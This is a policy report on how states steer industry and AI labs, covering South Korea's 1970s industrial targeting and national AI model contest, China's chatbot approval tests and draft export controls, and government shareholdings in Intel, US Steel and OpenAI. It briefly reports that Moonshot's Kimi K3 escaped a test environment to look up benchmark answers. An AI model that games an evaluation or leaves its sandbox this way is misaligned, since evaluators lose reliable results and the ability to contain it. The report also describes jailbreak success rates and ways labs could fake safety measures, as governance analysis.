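In 1973 the government moved from promoting exports of every kind to building up six sectors: steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. Its motive was partly military. President Nixon had announced in 1969 that the United States would no longer defend its Asian allies directly, and South Korea had no arms industry. Subsidized "policy loans" made up half of all domestic credit, and their interest rates averaged five percentage points below the benchmark.

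Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, measures the result by comparing the targeted industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing from 1967 to 1986:

effect = (change in targeted industries) − (change in other industries)

The subtraction removes the effects of anything that lifted all of Korean industry at once, such as growing world trade. Output in the targeted industries grew by over 100% more than in the others, relative to the years before the drive, and labor productivity ended up more than 15% higher. Targeted industries were also 10 percentage points more likely to become internationally competitive exporters. Much of the gain lasted after the drive ended in 1979, and some appeared only then. Industries that bought the new steel and machinery also grew. Beason and Weinstein had found no similar gains in Japan.

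The comparison assumes that the two sets of industries would have kept to their earlier paths without the policy. But planners picked sectors they thought Korea could master, drawing partly on a Japanese plan, and some of these might have grown quickly anyway. Lane addresses this by checking trends before 1973 and by comparing the Korean industries with the same industries abroad. The World Bank's 1969 conclusion that Korea had no comparative advantage in steel also supports his case.

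A bigger gap in the evidence for reciprocity is that the targeted industries received cheap loans and government pressure together. The estimates therefore cannot show how much the pressure added, or whether the loans alone produced the whole effect.

### When the groups became too big to punish

The government wanted large plants and usually let only a few firms into each industry, so it had few alternatives when one did badly. The combined sales of the ten largest business groups equaled about 15% of national income in 1974 and 67% a decade later. Sales count the same goods more than once, so the groups' true share of the economy was smaller. The banks had lent these groups so much that ending support for one could bring down its lenders too.

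Officials did try to hold the groups back. K-Developedia describes a system for managing their credit and early measures that pushed them to sell shares to the public. But the government sold its commercial banks in the 1980s, although it kept a strong influence over their lending. In the 1990s it also let companies borrow more freely from lightly supervised finance houses and from abroad, so a group could raise money without first showing officials its export figures.

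By 1997 the 30 largest groups owed about five times as much as their shareholders had invested. Hanbo, a steelmaker that had paid politicians to keep its loans coming, collapsed that January, and the carmaker Kia was in trouble by summer. Foreign banks then called in their loans, the won fell, and in December the government accepted a rescue led by the International Monetary Fund. Daewoo kept borrowing even after the rescue, until it failed in 1999.

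In the inequality d × p × L > C, the chance that the government would dare to act, p, had fallen. Officials could still detect poor performance, and losing credit would still have ruined a group.

### Exports and safety measures

Exports suited this method unusually well. Customs officers could count them, and firms could not easily fake them, because payment arrived in foreign currency through a bank. Foreign buyers had no reason to accept bad goods to please the Korean government. Only one of the 155 answers for 1976 in Amsden's survey mentioned worse product quality. When the state is the customer, as the US military was for early computer chips, it has to judge quality itself.

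Some safety measures at AI labs can be counted just as easily, but few have such an independent judge:

| Measure | Can officials count it? | How could a lab fake it? | Who else would notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks of outside testing before release | Yes | Hand over a different version | The testers, if they can compare versions |
| Share of computing spent on safety research | Yes | Relabel ordinary research | Only the lab's staff |
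| Resistance to jailbreaks | Yes, for known attacks | Train the model on those attacks | Users who try new ones |
| Protection of model weights against theft | Partly | Prepare for an announced inspection | Thieves, who keep quiet |
| Controls on models used only inside the lab | Hardly | Leave incidents out of reports | Only the lab's staff |

Jailbreak resistance is the measure most like exports, because outsiders will attack a released model regardless of the ministry's opinion of it. But these attacks test the model only after release, when the lab can no longer recall a model with public weights. A research spending target is the weakest of the five, since a lab can meet it by changing how it accounts for its spending.

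Accident rates make a poor performance target because accidents are rare. Suppose that one lab has a 1% chance of a disaster each year and another has a 5% chance. The first has a 95% chance of getting through five years without one (0.99⁵), and the second has a 77% chance (0.95⁵). Officials would therefore learn little from five clean years about which lab is safer, whereas Park had new export figures every month. A government that wants to reward safety has to reward precautions that it hopes will work.

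### The contest for a national AI model

The South Korean government now uses a similar method to develop AI. In June 2025 it launched a contest to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that can serve as the base for other products. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that the goal was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, NC AI, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage. It gave them computing power and data, and eliminated teams in rounds.

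The computing power comes in half-year portions, so a team that is eliminated stops receiving it. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, puts the supply at about 768 Nvidia B200 processors in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second. An official said at a briefing that renting the second portion would cost about 40 billion won (some $30 million) per team (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*). Losing this support would hurt a startup far more than SK Telecom or LG.

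In January 2026 the ministry eliminated two well-known competitors, NC AI and Naver Cloud, which is part of the country's largest internet company. Naver's model used a component from the Chinese company Alibaba and failed a requirement that models be independently developed. But the ministry then changed the rules and reopened the contest to one more team, choosing Motif Technologies, a startup.

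Motif was the next to go, in August. The second round gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessment and 25 for users' ratings. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international benchmark, Motif's model scored 47, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. It still had the lowest total. The index counted for only 25 of the 100 points, which shrank Motif's lead over LG to four:

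(47 − 31) × 25/100 = 4 points

The ministry said Motif had done less well on usability. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif asked for the detailed scores and the experts' reasons, and asked whether users had been told whose model they were testing. The ministry replied that the teams had agreed to the criteria beforehand. It published average and top scores but withheld individual teams' results to avoid harming the companies.

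An outside benchmark is this contest's closest equivalent to a foreign buyer, but most of the points came from other sources. There are good reasons not to rely on a benchmark alone. Developers can train a model to do well on a known test, and critics had suspected some of this in the contest, although the benchmark's operator told the ministry that it had found no sign of systematic memorization. Experts and users can also catch weaknesses that a benchmark misses. But relying on their judgment gives officials more discretion and losing teams less reason to believe that performance decided the result.

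The published scoring weights had no separate category for safety. The ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management, so the experts evidently considered such qualities. But its stated reasons for eliminating Naver and Motif concerned independence and usability, and it announced no minimum level of safety that a team had to meet to stay in. A team could therefore sensibly spend its next month on usability rather than safety.

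The target has also moved. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that officials now accept that leading models have advanced too fast for the original plan. The government still intends to pick two finalists in February 2027, but a separate frontier program will start a month later with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), and it is unclear whether the winners will get everything they were promised. Unlike a firm that met an export target in 1970 and knew what it would receive, the AI teams are competing for a prize that may be worth less by the time they win it.

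### The AI Basic Act

South Korea also regulates AI safety directly through its AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026. The act's duties for large models cover models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations that also meet other criteria, such as a potentially serious effect on people's lives or safety. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

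The state's own chips would not have taken a contest team to that threshold. If each B200 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, then six months of work by 1,000 of them comes to

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds = 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

about a sixth of the way. The new frontier program is different. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that it will buy 10,000 processors of a newer type. Even at the older speed, these could pass the threshold in about four months, and a government that had paid for the model would then have to supervise it. METI was in much the same position with nuclear power.

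Enforcement is mild so far. The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, about $22,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. No lab would change a release plan to avoid a fine that small. An order to stop could cost a company far more, but the ministry may be reluctant to issue one because it also wants the company to succeed.

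Debate in the law's first year has centered more on the rules for "high-impact" uses, such as hiring and medical care, than on large models. 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports industry complaints that the criteria for these uses are unclear. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that in November critics were still saying the law left unclear who had which duties and who would pay when an AI system acting on its own caused harm. Amendments that took effect in July told public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy. In August, the government issued national AI ethics principles. *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) points out that these have no legal force.

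### What a state could still ration

Park's method depended on companies having few other affordable sources of money. A manufacturer that lost its bank loans in 1970 had to borrow from informal lenders at interest rates of 40% or more. A leading AI lab can raise money on the stock market, and Anthropic's listing alone raised over 20 times the budget of South Korea's frontier program. Even companies in that program must match the government's investment with private funds, so the state will not be their only backer.

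Computing power is better suited to conditions than cash. A state that lends chips for six months at a time can ask before each renewal whether outside testers have had access to the latest model, much as MITI could reconsider a company's import quota. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, notes that world trade rules now limit the use of export targets as a condition for subsidies, but these limits do not apply to a requirement to test a model. The approach would work on startups and universities but would have little effect on a lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts of its own.

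Even the richest labs need electricity and land, and they cannot get a new power line built quickly. South Korea already requires an assessment of a large data center's effect on the grid before the center can connect. A government could add conditions on the models trained there, such as notice of large training runs or access for inspectors. It would have to set them before the data center is built, because afterward it could withhold little except the power itself, and cutting that off would also hurt any hospitals and banks that rent machines there. Labs can also train their models in other countries, so the conditions would work only if suitable sites are scarce there too.

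## Permission to operate: China and its technology companies

A Chinese lab can raise money and rent computers itself, but it needs the state's permission to release a chatbot to the Chinese public. The government can also stop a company's stock market listing, remove its app from app stores or keep its technology from leaving the country. It has these powers even over companies in which it owns few or no shares. Scholars disagree about how much it relies on them.

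### Investor, regulator and customer

Cheng and Lim (2025) find in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path* that the Chinese government controls AI companies less than outsiders usually assume, whether as investor, regulator or customer. They reject the common picture of these companies as instruments of the state. Their evidence comes from company charters, annual reports, procurement contracts and policy documents.

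The state's investments are small. The science ministry named 15 companies "AI national champions" between 2017 and 2019, and state bodies owned an average of 6.17% of them in December 2024. Ten of the 15 had no state shareholder. The average drops to 3.6% without the surveillance camera maker Hikvision, which was 41.6% state-owned.

The Chinese state can influence a company through a small stake. A subsidiary of state-owned China Mobile held about 12% of the speech recognition company iFlytek in 2021 and nominated a member of the board committee that advises on long-term strategy. The state also uses Communist Party committees inside companies and special management shares, which are tiny holdings that carry a board seat or veto rights. The founders of Tencent, Baidu and JD.com have held positions in national political bodies.

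Cheng and Lim argue that local governments rely more on money than on orders. The central government sets the goals, and cities and provinces pursue them with subsidies, tax relief, land and investment funds. Local officials also enforce some rules loosely in industries they want to grow, and companies help shape new rules through consultations and private talks.

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, argues that autocracy and AI innovation strengthen each other. One common version of this idea is that government contracts give companies data they could not get elsewhere. Cheng and Lim reply that contracts and regulations tightly restrict what companies may do with government data, so they often use synthetic, public or in-house data instead.

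Other scholars think force plays a larger role. In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes Chinese regulation of internet companies as swinging between long periods of leniency and sudden crackdowns. Agencies hold back until the top leadership signals that it wants action, then compete to show zeal. In *Techno-Federalism*, Wu sees the technology industry in both the United States and China as a third regulatory force, alongside central and local government, that exploits differences between localities.

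These accounts mostly concern different demands, so they conflict less than they seem to. Money works when a city wants a company to open a research center or take up a new line of work, and a company that declines loses only the money. Central regulators can take away a company's customers, and they have used that power to press demands about finance, data and what the public reads.

Cheng and Lim's evidence shows how officials approach companies but not how much the companies changed, because they did not set out to measure outcomes. It also doesn't show whether companies accept subsidies because they want them or because they are afraid to refuse. Their list of champions includes Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which train large models, but it predates DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two of the leading Chinese labs.

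### Ant Group and Didi

Chinese founders had good reason for such fear after 2020. Ant Group ran Alipay, one of China's two main payment apps, and arranged loans through it. In late October 2020 Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulators were stifling innovation. Four financial regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives on November 2. On November 3, two days before trading was to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing, and the Hong Kong listing stopped too. The offering would have raised about $34 billion, more than any previous one.

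The regulators had a serious complaint, because banks and other investors carried nearly all the risk of the loans that Ant arranged, while Ant kept only about 2% on its own books. Draft rules published on the day of the summons would have required online lenders to fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank, giving Ant more reason to care whether borrowers could repay. But The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi Jinping had personally decided to halt the listing after Ma's speech. As with the Kukje group in South Korea, a sound official reason coincided with a political one, and other companies could not tell which had mattered more.

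Ant spent the next two and a half years reorganizing. It applied to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision, moved its consumer lending into a separately licensed company and closed a popular program in which members shared one another's medical costs. Ma's voting power fell from just over 50% to about 6%. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan. In 2021 they had fined Alibaba, which Ma also founded, 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market position.

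Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed in New York on June 30, 2021, although the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), had reportedly urged it to wait. Two days later the CAC opened a cybersecurity review and barred Didi from signing up new users. On July 4 it told app stores to remove the app. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022. The next month, the CAC fined it for 16 kinds of violation, including the illegal collection of passengers' facial recognition data, and fined its two top executives 1 million yuan each. Didi could not sign up new users again until January 2023.

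| | Ant Group | Didi |
|---|---|---|
| Money from the listing | None (about $34bn planned) | $4.4bn |
| Fine | 7.12bn yuan (about $985m) | 8.03bn yuan (about $1.2bn) |
| Company's value before | About $315bn | About $68bn |
| Company's value afterward | About $79bn (July 2023) | About $11bn (June 2022) |
| Fall in value ÷ fine | About 240 | About 48 |

Falling markets explain part of the drop in value, but the fines were clearly a small share of what these companies lost. In the inequality d × p × L > C, L was the permission to list, lend or take on new customers. The two cases also raised every other technology company's estimate of p, the chance that the state acts, because the government had shown it would accept large losses to get its way.

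The crackdown also hurt China. Its largest internet companies together lost more than $1 trillion in market value, and the money Chinese companies raised by listing in New York fell from nearly $13 billion in 2021 to about $500 million in 2022. The crackdown cannot account for all of this, since pandemic lockdowns, rising interest rates and a dispute with Washington over audits came in the same period.

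The government later tried to reassure founders. In February 2025 Xi met several, including Ma and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, and a law to promote private business followed in May. The leadership wants Chinese labs to catch up with American ones, and treating DeepSeek as it treated Didi would hinder that effort, so p may now be lower for an AI lab than it was for a ride-hailing app.

### How a chatbot gets approved

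The CAC and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI in July 2023, which took effect that August. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company that develops a model but does not offer it to the public is exempt. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people need a security assessment and must file details of their algorithms with the regulator. In practice, these requirements cover any chatbot open to the public.

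A startup in Hangzhou that wants to launch an AI service first tests its training data and model, or hires an outside assessor to test them. It then sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), along with its user agreement, data-labeling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Provincial officials check the documents and try out the model before passing the case to the CAC in Beijing, which can run its own tests. If the CAC accepts the service, it publishes the service's name and a filing number, which the company has to display. A company that only builds an app on someone else's approved model can register with the province, which is simpler.

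The national cybersecurity standards committee published the tests in a technical document in February 2024, and a national standard with the same approach took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values," such as harming the national image or inciting people to overthrow the state, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, infringements of personal rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

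The company needs at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and another 500, on subjects such as Chinese politics, history and religion, that it should not refuse. Testers then draw samples from each set:

| What the test measures | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers across all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% |
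| Refusal of forbidden questions | 300 | At least 95%, or 285 refusals |
| Refusal of permitted questions | 300 | At most 5%, or 15 refusals |

The last test keeps a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. Reviewers must also read at least 4,000 items of the training data, which passes only if they find at least 96% of those items acceptable.

A company that fails cannot open its service, but it can change the model and apply again. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that one AI company in Hangzhou had failed on its first attempt and was not sure why. It asked other companies for advice, adjusted its model by guesswork and passed on the second attempt. The process took months. Officials can also order corrections to a running service or suspend it. In 2024 a district office in Chongqing made an AI writing site switch off its text generator for 15 days.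 The following year, the CAC took action against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a national campaign.

The system has delayed releases. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on August 31, when the first approvals came through. Baidu already had a working product and a long waiting list, and American companies had been offering their chatbots to the public for months. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the full procedure, which included tests that their makers might not otherwise have run in this form.

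### What the tests leave out

The required tests assess the content of a model's answers to users. They don't measure whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it can evade its operators' control. The 2024 document directs companies to pay attention to such dangers but contains no test questions or pass marks for them.

In a September 2025 evaluation, CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI is part of a rival government, which may have influenced what it chose to measure. Still, the results are what one would expect if Chinese companies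 face much closer checks on political answers than on resistance to jailbreaks.

Chinese institutions have begun to address the dangerous abilities of AI, mostly through voluntary measures. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework that sets red lines for dangerous abilities, and the laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models against it. That September, a government-backed committee issued new guidance that discusses loss of control over AI and the misuse of models to make weapons, but does not require labs to test for either before releasing a model.

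The Chinese labs have disclosed little. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, graded eight developers on safety in December 2025. It gave DeepSeek and Zhipu, another leading Chinese lab, a D, and Alibaba a D-minus. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also got grades in this range, so Chinese rules cannot fully explain the low grades.

A more recent example is Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the company released on July 16, 2026. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by July 27, which would let anyone run it on their own computers and modify it. Between those dates, CAISI and its British counterpart tested how well K3 could hack. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the newest models with strong hacking skills. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine,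 K3 scored 32%, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and US frontier models averaged 76.2% (Forkast, 2026).

The testers also found that K3's safeguards did not block offensive hacking. Moonshot went ahead with the open release. Meanwhile, Beijing's city government had publicized the model in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), which emphasizes its size and performance. China's approval system did not require a test like the one the two foreign governments ran, and local officials had reason to be proud of the release.

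### The draft export controls of October 2026

The 2023 measures regulate services inside China, and it is less clear whether they cover a company that only posts its weights for others to download. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 items, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalog of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. An earlier addition to the catalog, in August 2020, covered TikTok's recommendation algorithm and gave the Chinese government a veto over the sale that Washington was demanding.

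According to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), the AI items also cover chip design and large computing clusters. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report the commerce ministry's explanation of how the rules would apply:

| What a Chinese company wants to do | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Offer a model abroad through a website, an app or an API (a connection for other software) | Outside the controls |
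| Run a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic license |
| Release restricted technology as open source | Automatic license |
| Share technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
| Install a restricted model on other servers abroad | License required |
| Export technology for finding software flaws with AI | License generally required |
| Export AI technology that writes and mutates malware | Banned |

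The ministry cited AI misuse as one reason for the controls and said malware technology could endanger critical infrastructure and defense systems. But most of its other public examples are more about keeping secrets and valuable technology in the country. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists proposed bans on exporting models trained on sensitive national data and agents that serve defense or core government work. Such bans could protect the state without making any model safer for its users in China.

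The draft treats open-source releases leniently by giving them an automatic license, which lets a company export almost as soon as it has filed. Officials would learn of a release but would have little time to test the model first. The short time for testing matters more for weights than for a chatbot, because a chatbot's maker can still correct or withdraw it. The draft would give the state better information about open releases, and perhaps the means to restrict them later, but would not by itself require a safety test.

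Officials had considered stricter rules. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu from June 2026, with options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a Q&A carried by the state broadcaster, the commerce ministry's spokesperson said officials had consulted the main companies before publishing the draft. The result is much milder than the strictest option. This fits Cheng and Lim's view that Chinese companies help shape the rules that govern them, although officials had their own reason to spare open models, which have spread Chinese technology around the world.

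The public could comment on the draft until November 15, but companies had to register exports of the listed technologies from the day it appeared, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that by October 22 DeepSeek and the lab MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. They complied within a week, but registering was a small burden and did not stop them from releasing anything.

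### Moonshot and the hacking data

Moonshot announced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, one week after the draft. The company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the simulated tasks the model practiced on, but kept general programming skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's reason, that its open weights should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability."

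Moonshot measured the effect on its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the older K3 solved 33.3% and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 85.7%. The size of the sacrifice depends on the comparison:

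(90.5 − 81.0) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 ÷ 57.2 ≈ 17%

The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3 and doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Even so, the model Moonshot released is far better at hacking than the one whose weak safeguards worried the American and British testers in July.

Removing the material from training is a stronger precaution than teaching a model to refuse, because a user cannot talk a model into using skills it does not have. But anyone with suitable data and enough computing power can train an open model further and restore some of the missing skills. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls Moonshot's account of the cuts frank and unusual for a product launch. The company gave up something of value, since it could have published the more capable version and advertised a higher score.

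It is much harder to show that the Chinese state was involved. The timing looks suggestive, since the draft would ban exports of malware technology and restrict tools for finding software flaws. Moonshot's lawyers might well have preferred an open model that looked as little like either as possible. But the company had to choose its training data before training the model, so it had probably made the decision before October 16. It could have heard about the government's plans earlier, but the reports of the summer talks do not list Moonshot as a participant.

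Moonshot also faced other pressures. K3 had drawn criticism in August for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. In July the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and a model that foreign governments regard as a hacking tool could have further damaged the company's standing in Washington. Moonshot also sells to businesses abroad that care about security.

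The comparison with DeepSeek is slight evidence against the idea that officials had told every lab to make such cuts. DeepSeek faces the same authorities in Beijing, and its open model scored higher on Moonshot's test than K3.1 Pro did, but DeepSeek may have made cuts without announcing them. Moonshot's decision is a real safety measure, and on the public record the company took it voluntarily. Better evidence of state influence would be an official request that came to light, or similar cuts at several Chinese labs soon after the final export catalog takes effect.

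## Small state shareholdings and seats inside the firm

A government can also own part of a company. Cheng and Lim found that Chinese state bodies own little of the country's AI companies. Some of their smallest holdings, however, carry unusual rights. The US government owns about 10% of the chipmaker Intel but has almost no say in its affairs. It also holds a single share in US Steel that lets the president block a plant closure. In 2026 the US government also discussed taking stakes in AI labs.

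### What a share can carry

A shareholding can give a state part of the profits, a vote, information, a director on the board or a veto over named decisions. The size of the holding is a poor guide to which of these the state gets.

An ordinary share without votes, like most of those Amazon and Google own in Anthropic, is mainly a claim on profits. An ordinary voting share lets its owner help elect directors and approve mergers, but a small shareholder loses whenever larger shareholders disagree with it. A state that bought voting shares in Anthropic could not outvote the founders' company.

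A special management share, or golden share, gives its holder rights written into the company's charter. These usually include a board seat or a list of decisions that need the holder's consent, and a single share is enough to confer them. Caixin Global's *With Golden Shares, Governments Rewrite the M&A Rulebook* (2026) gives two recent European examples. Britain can stop Royal Mail from moving its headquarters or tax residence, and France has a board seat at a former Sanofi subsidiary.

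### China's 1% holdings

In 2016 China's media regulator advised state bodies taking special management shares to ask for at least 1% of the company, a board seat and the right to review content. Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* reports that in 2017 the internet regulator (CAC) ordered online news services to adopt the system.

A state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in April 2021 and put an official, Wu Shugang, in one of its three board seats. In January 2023, a fund set up by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary. The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023) reports that the purpose was to tighten control over content on Alibaba's video site Youku and browser UCWeb. The subsidiary's new director had the same name as a mid-level CAC official.

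The rights that came with many of these deals are unclear. In Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, Angela Huyue Zhang says the shares in ByteDance and the social network Weibo let the government appoint a director, veto important decisions and influence content more directly. Yu, Liu and Disis report analysts' guesses that the holdings might also give officials access to data. None of these accounts describes a director delaying an AI model or asking for more tests. Alibaba developed its Qwen models in its cloud division, not in the unit where the CAC's fund bought its share.

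Communist Party committees are a separate channel of influence that does not depend on shares. The party's rules call for a branch wherever at least three members work, and Chinese company law requires firms to accommodate party activities. In a state-owned company, the committee discusses major decisions before the board makes them, but a private company's committee has no such formal role. It is supposed to promote party policy and see that the firm obeys the law, and its influence depends largely on who sits on it. When a senior executive is also the party secretary, outsiders cannot easily tell which role prompted a decision.

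In April 2018 regulators made ByteDance close a popular joke app. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, apologized publicly, promised to strengthen the party's work in the company and said it would expand its team of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. ByteDance already had a party committee but made these promises only after losing the app, so its need for permission to operate probably mattered more than the committee did.

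Larger state holdings have not visibly improved safety either. State funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu in March 2025, and the company still got a D for safety that December. The funds may never have asked for safety measures, so the grade is evidence only that buying shares does not improve safety by itself.

### Intel and US Steel

The Intel holding began as grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to bring chipmaking back to the United States. In August 2025 the Trump administration turned the unpaid part of those grants into a purchase of shares. Two months earlier, President Trump had approved the takeover of US Steel by Japan's Nippon Steel on condition that the government receive a golden share.

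| | Intel | US Steel |
|---|---|---|
| Holding | 433.3 million ordinary shares, about 10% | One "Class G" preferred share |
| Claim on profits | Yes | None |
| Board seat | None | One director |
| Information | No special rights | Whatever the director sees |
| Votes | Must follow Intel's board, with limited exceptions | Consent needed for listed decisions |
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Trump or a designee; under later presidents, the Treasury and Commerce departments |

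The government paid $20.47 for each Intel share, or $8.9 billion in all (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It also received a five-year warrant to buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share. The government can use the warrant only if Intel's share of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51% (Chowdhry, 2025, *Intel*). The warrant therefore discourages Intel from selling its factories, and comes closer to steering the company than any other part of the deal. Intel describes the rest as "passive ownership" in a statement quoted in OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).

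The government may even have lost influence by converting Intel's grants into shares. Particle.news' *U.S. Takes 10% Intel Stake by Converting CHIPS Grants* summarizes a company filing in which the Commerce Department agreed to treat Intel's obligations under the grants as discharged, as far as the law allowed. Those obligations included terms on labor, apprenticeships, share buybacks and excess profits. The government could have enforced these terms, but it gave them up for shares that it had promised to vote as Intel's board wished.

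The US Steel share has no financial value, and the government cannot sell it, according to press reports cited by the law firm Cravath. The full security agreement is secret, as Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* notes, but the companies have published the main rights. S&P Global lists decisions that need the president's consent, including cutting promised investment, moving production or jobs abroad, buying competitors in the United States and closing or idling American plants. US Steel also needs consent to change its name or move its headquarters. According to PublicSource, the White House controls these powers only while Trump is president. In November 2025, Trump appointed a Commerce Department lawyer to the board and let a senior Commerce official exercise the consent rights (*Letter From the President to United States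 Steel Corporation*).

The share had already affected one of US Steel's decisions. In September 2025 the company told workers at Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel slabs there, but it reversed the decision within weeks. The Wall Street Journal reported that before the reversal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called the company's chief executive to say that Trump would use the golden share to block the plan. This is good evidence that a veto over a named decision can work, at least when hundreds of workers will notice if the company breaks the rule, because US Steel changed its plan after the pressure even though keeping an unwanted plant running costs money.

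### A gift of 5% and a tax of 50%

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026). Talks resumed in spring 2026, and in early July the Financial Times reported a proposed stake of 5%, worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. OpenAI presented the stake as a way to share the gains from AI with the public, and wanted other labs to give up similar stakes. None had agreed, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. A source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026).

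Officials had not settled what the shares would be for. Lutnick favored a national wealth fund, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares in "Trump Accounts," savings accounts for American children, according to Fortune (2026). Nobody involved described the stake as a safety measure. Some observers doubted the stated purpose. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the offer to political insurance. *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, by Patterson and Mallaby, discusses whether OpenAI hoped for government contracts or wanted to reassure investors before a stock market listing.

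The talks were still preliminary in July. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, a deal would probably need an act of Congress because, unlike at Intel, no existing subsidy could pay for the shares. Public reports show no agreement as of early December 2026.

Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal is compulsory and much larger. The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on June 18, 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, payable in stock. It would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI work, within 90 days according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*.

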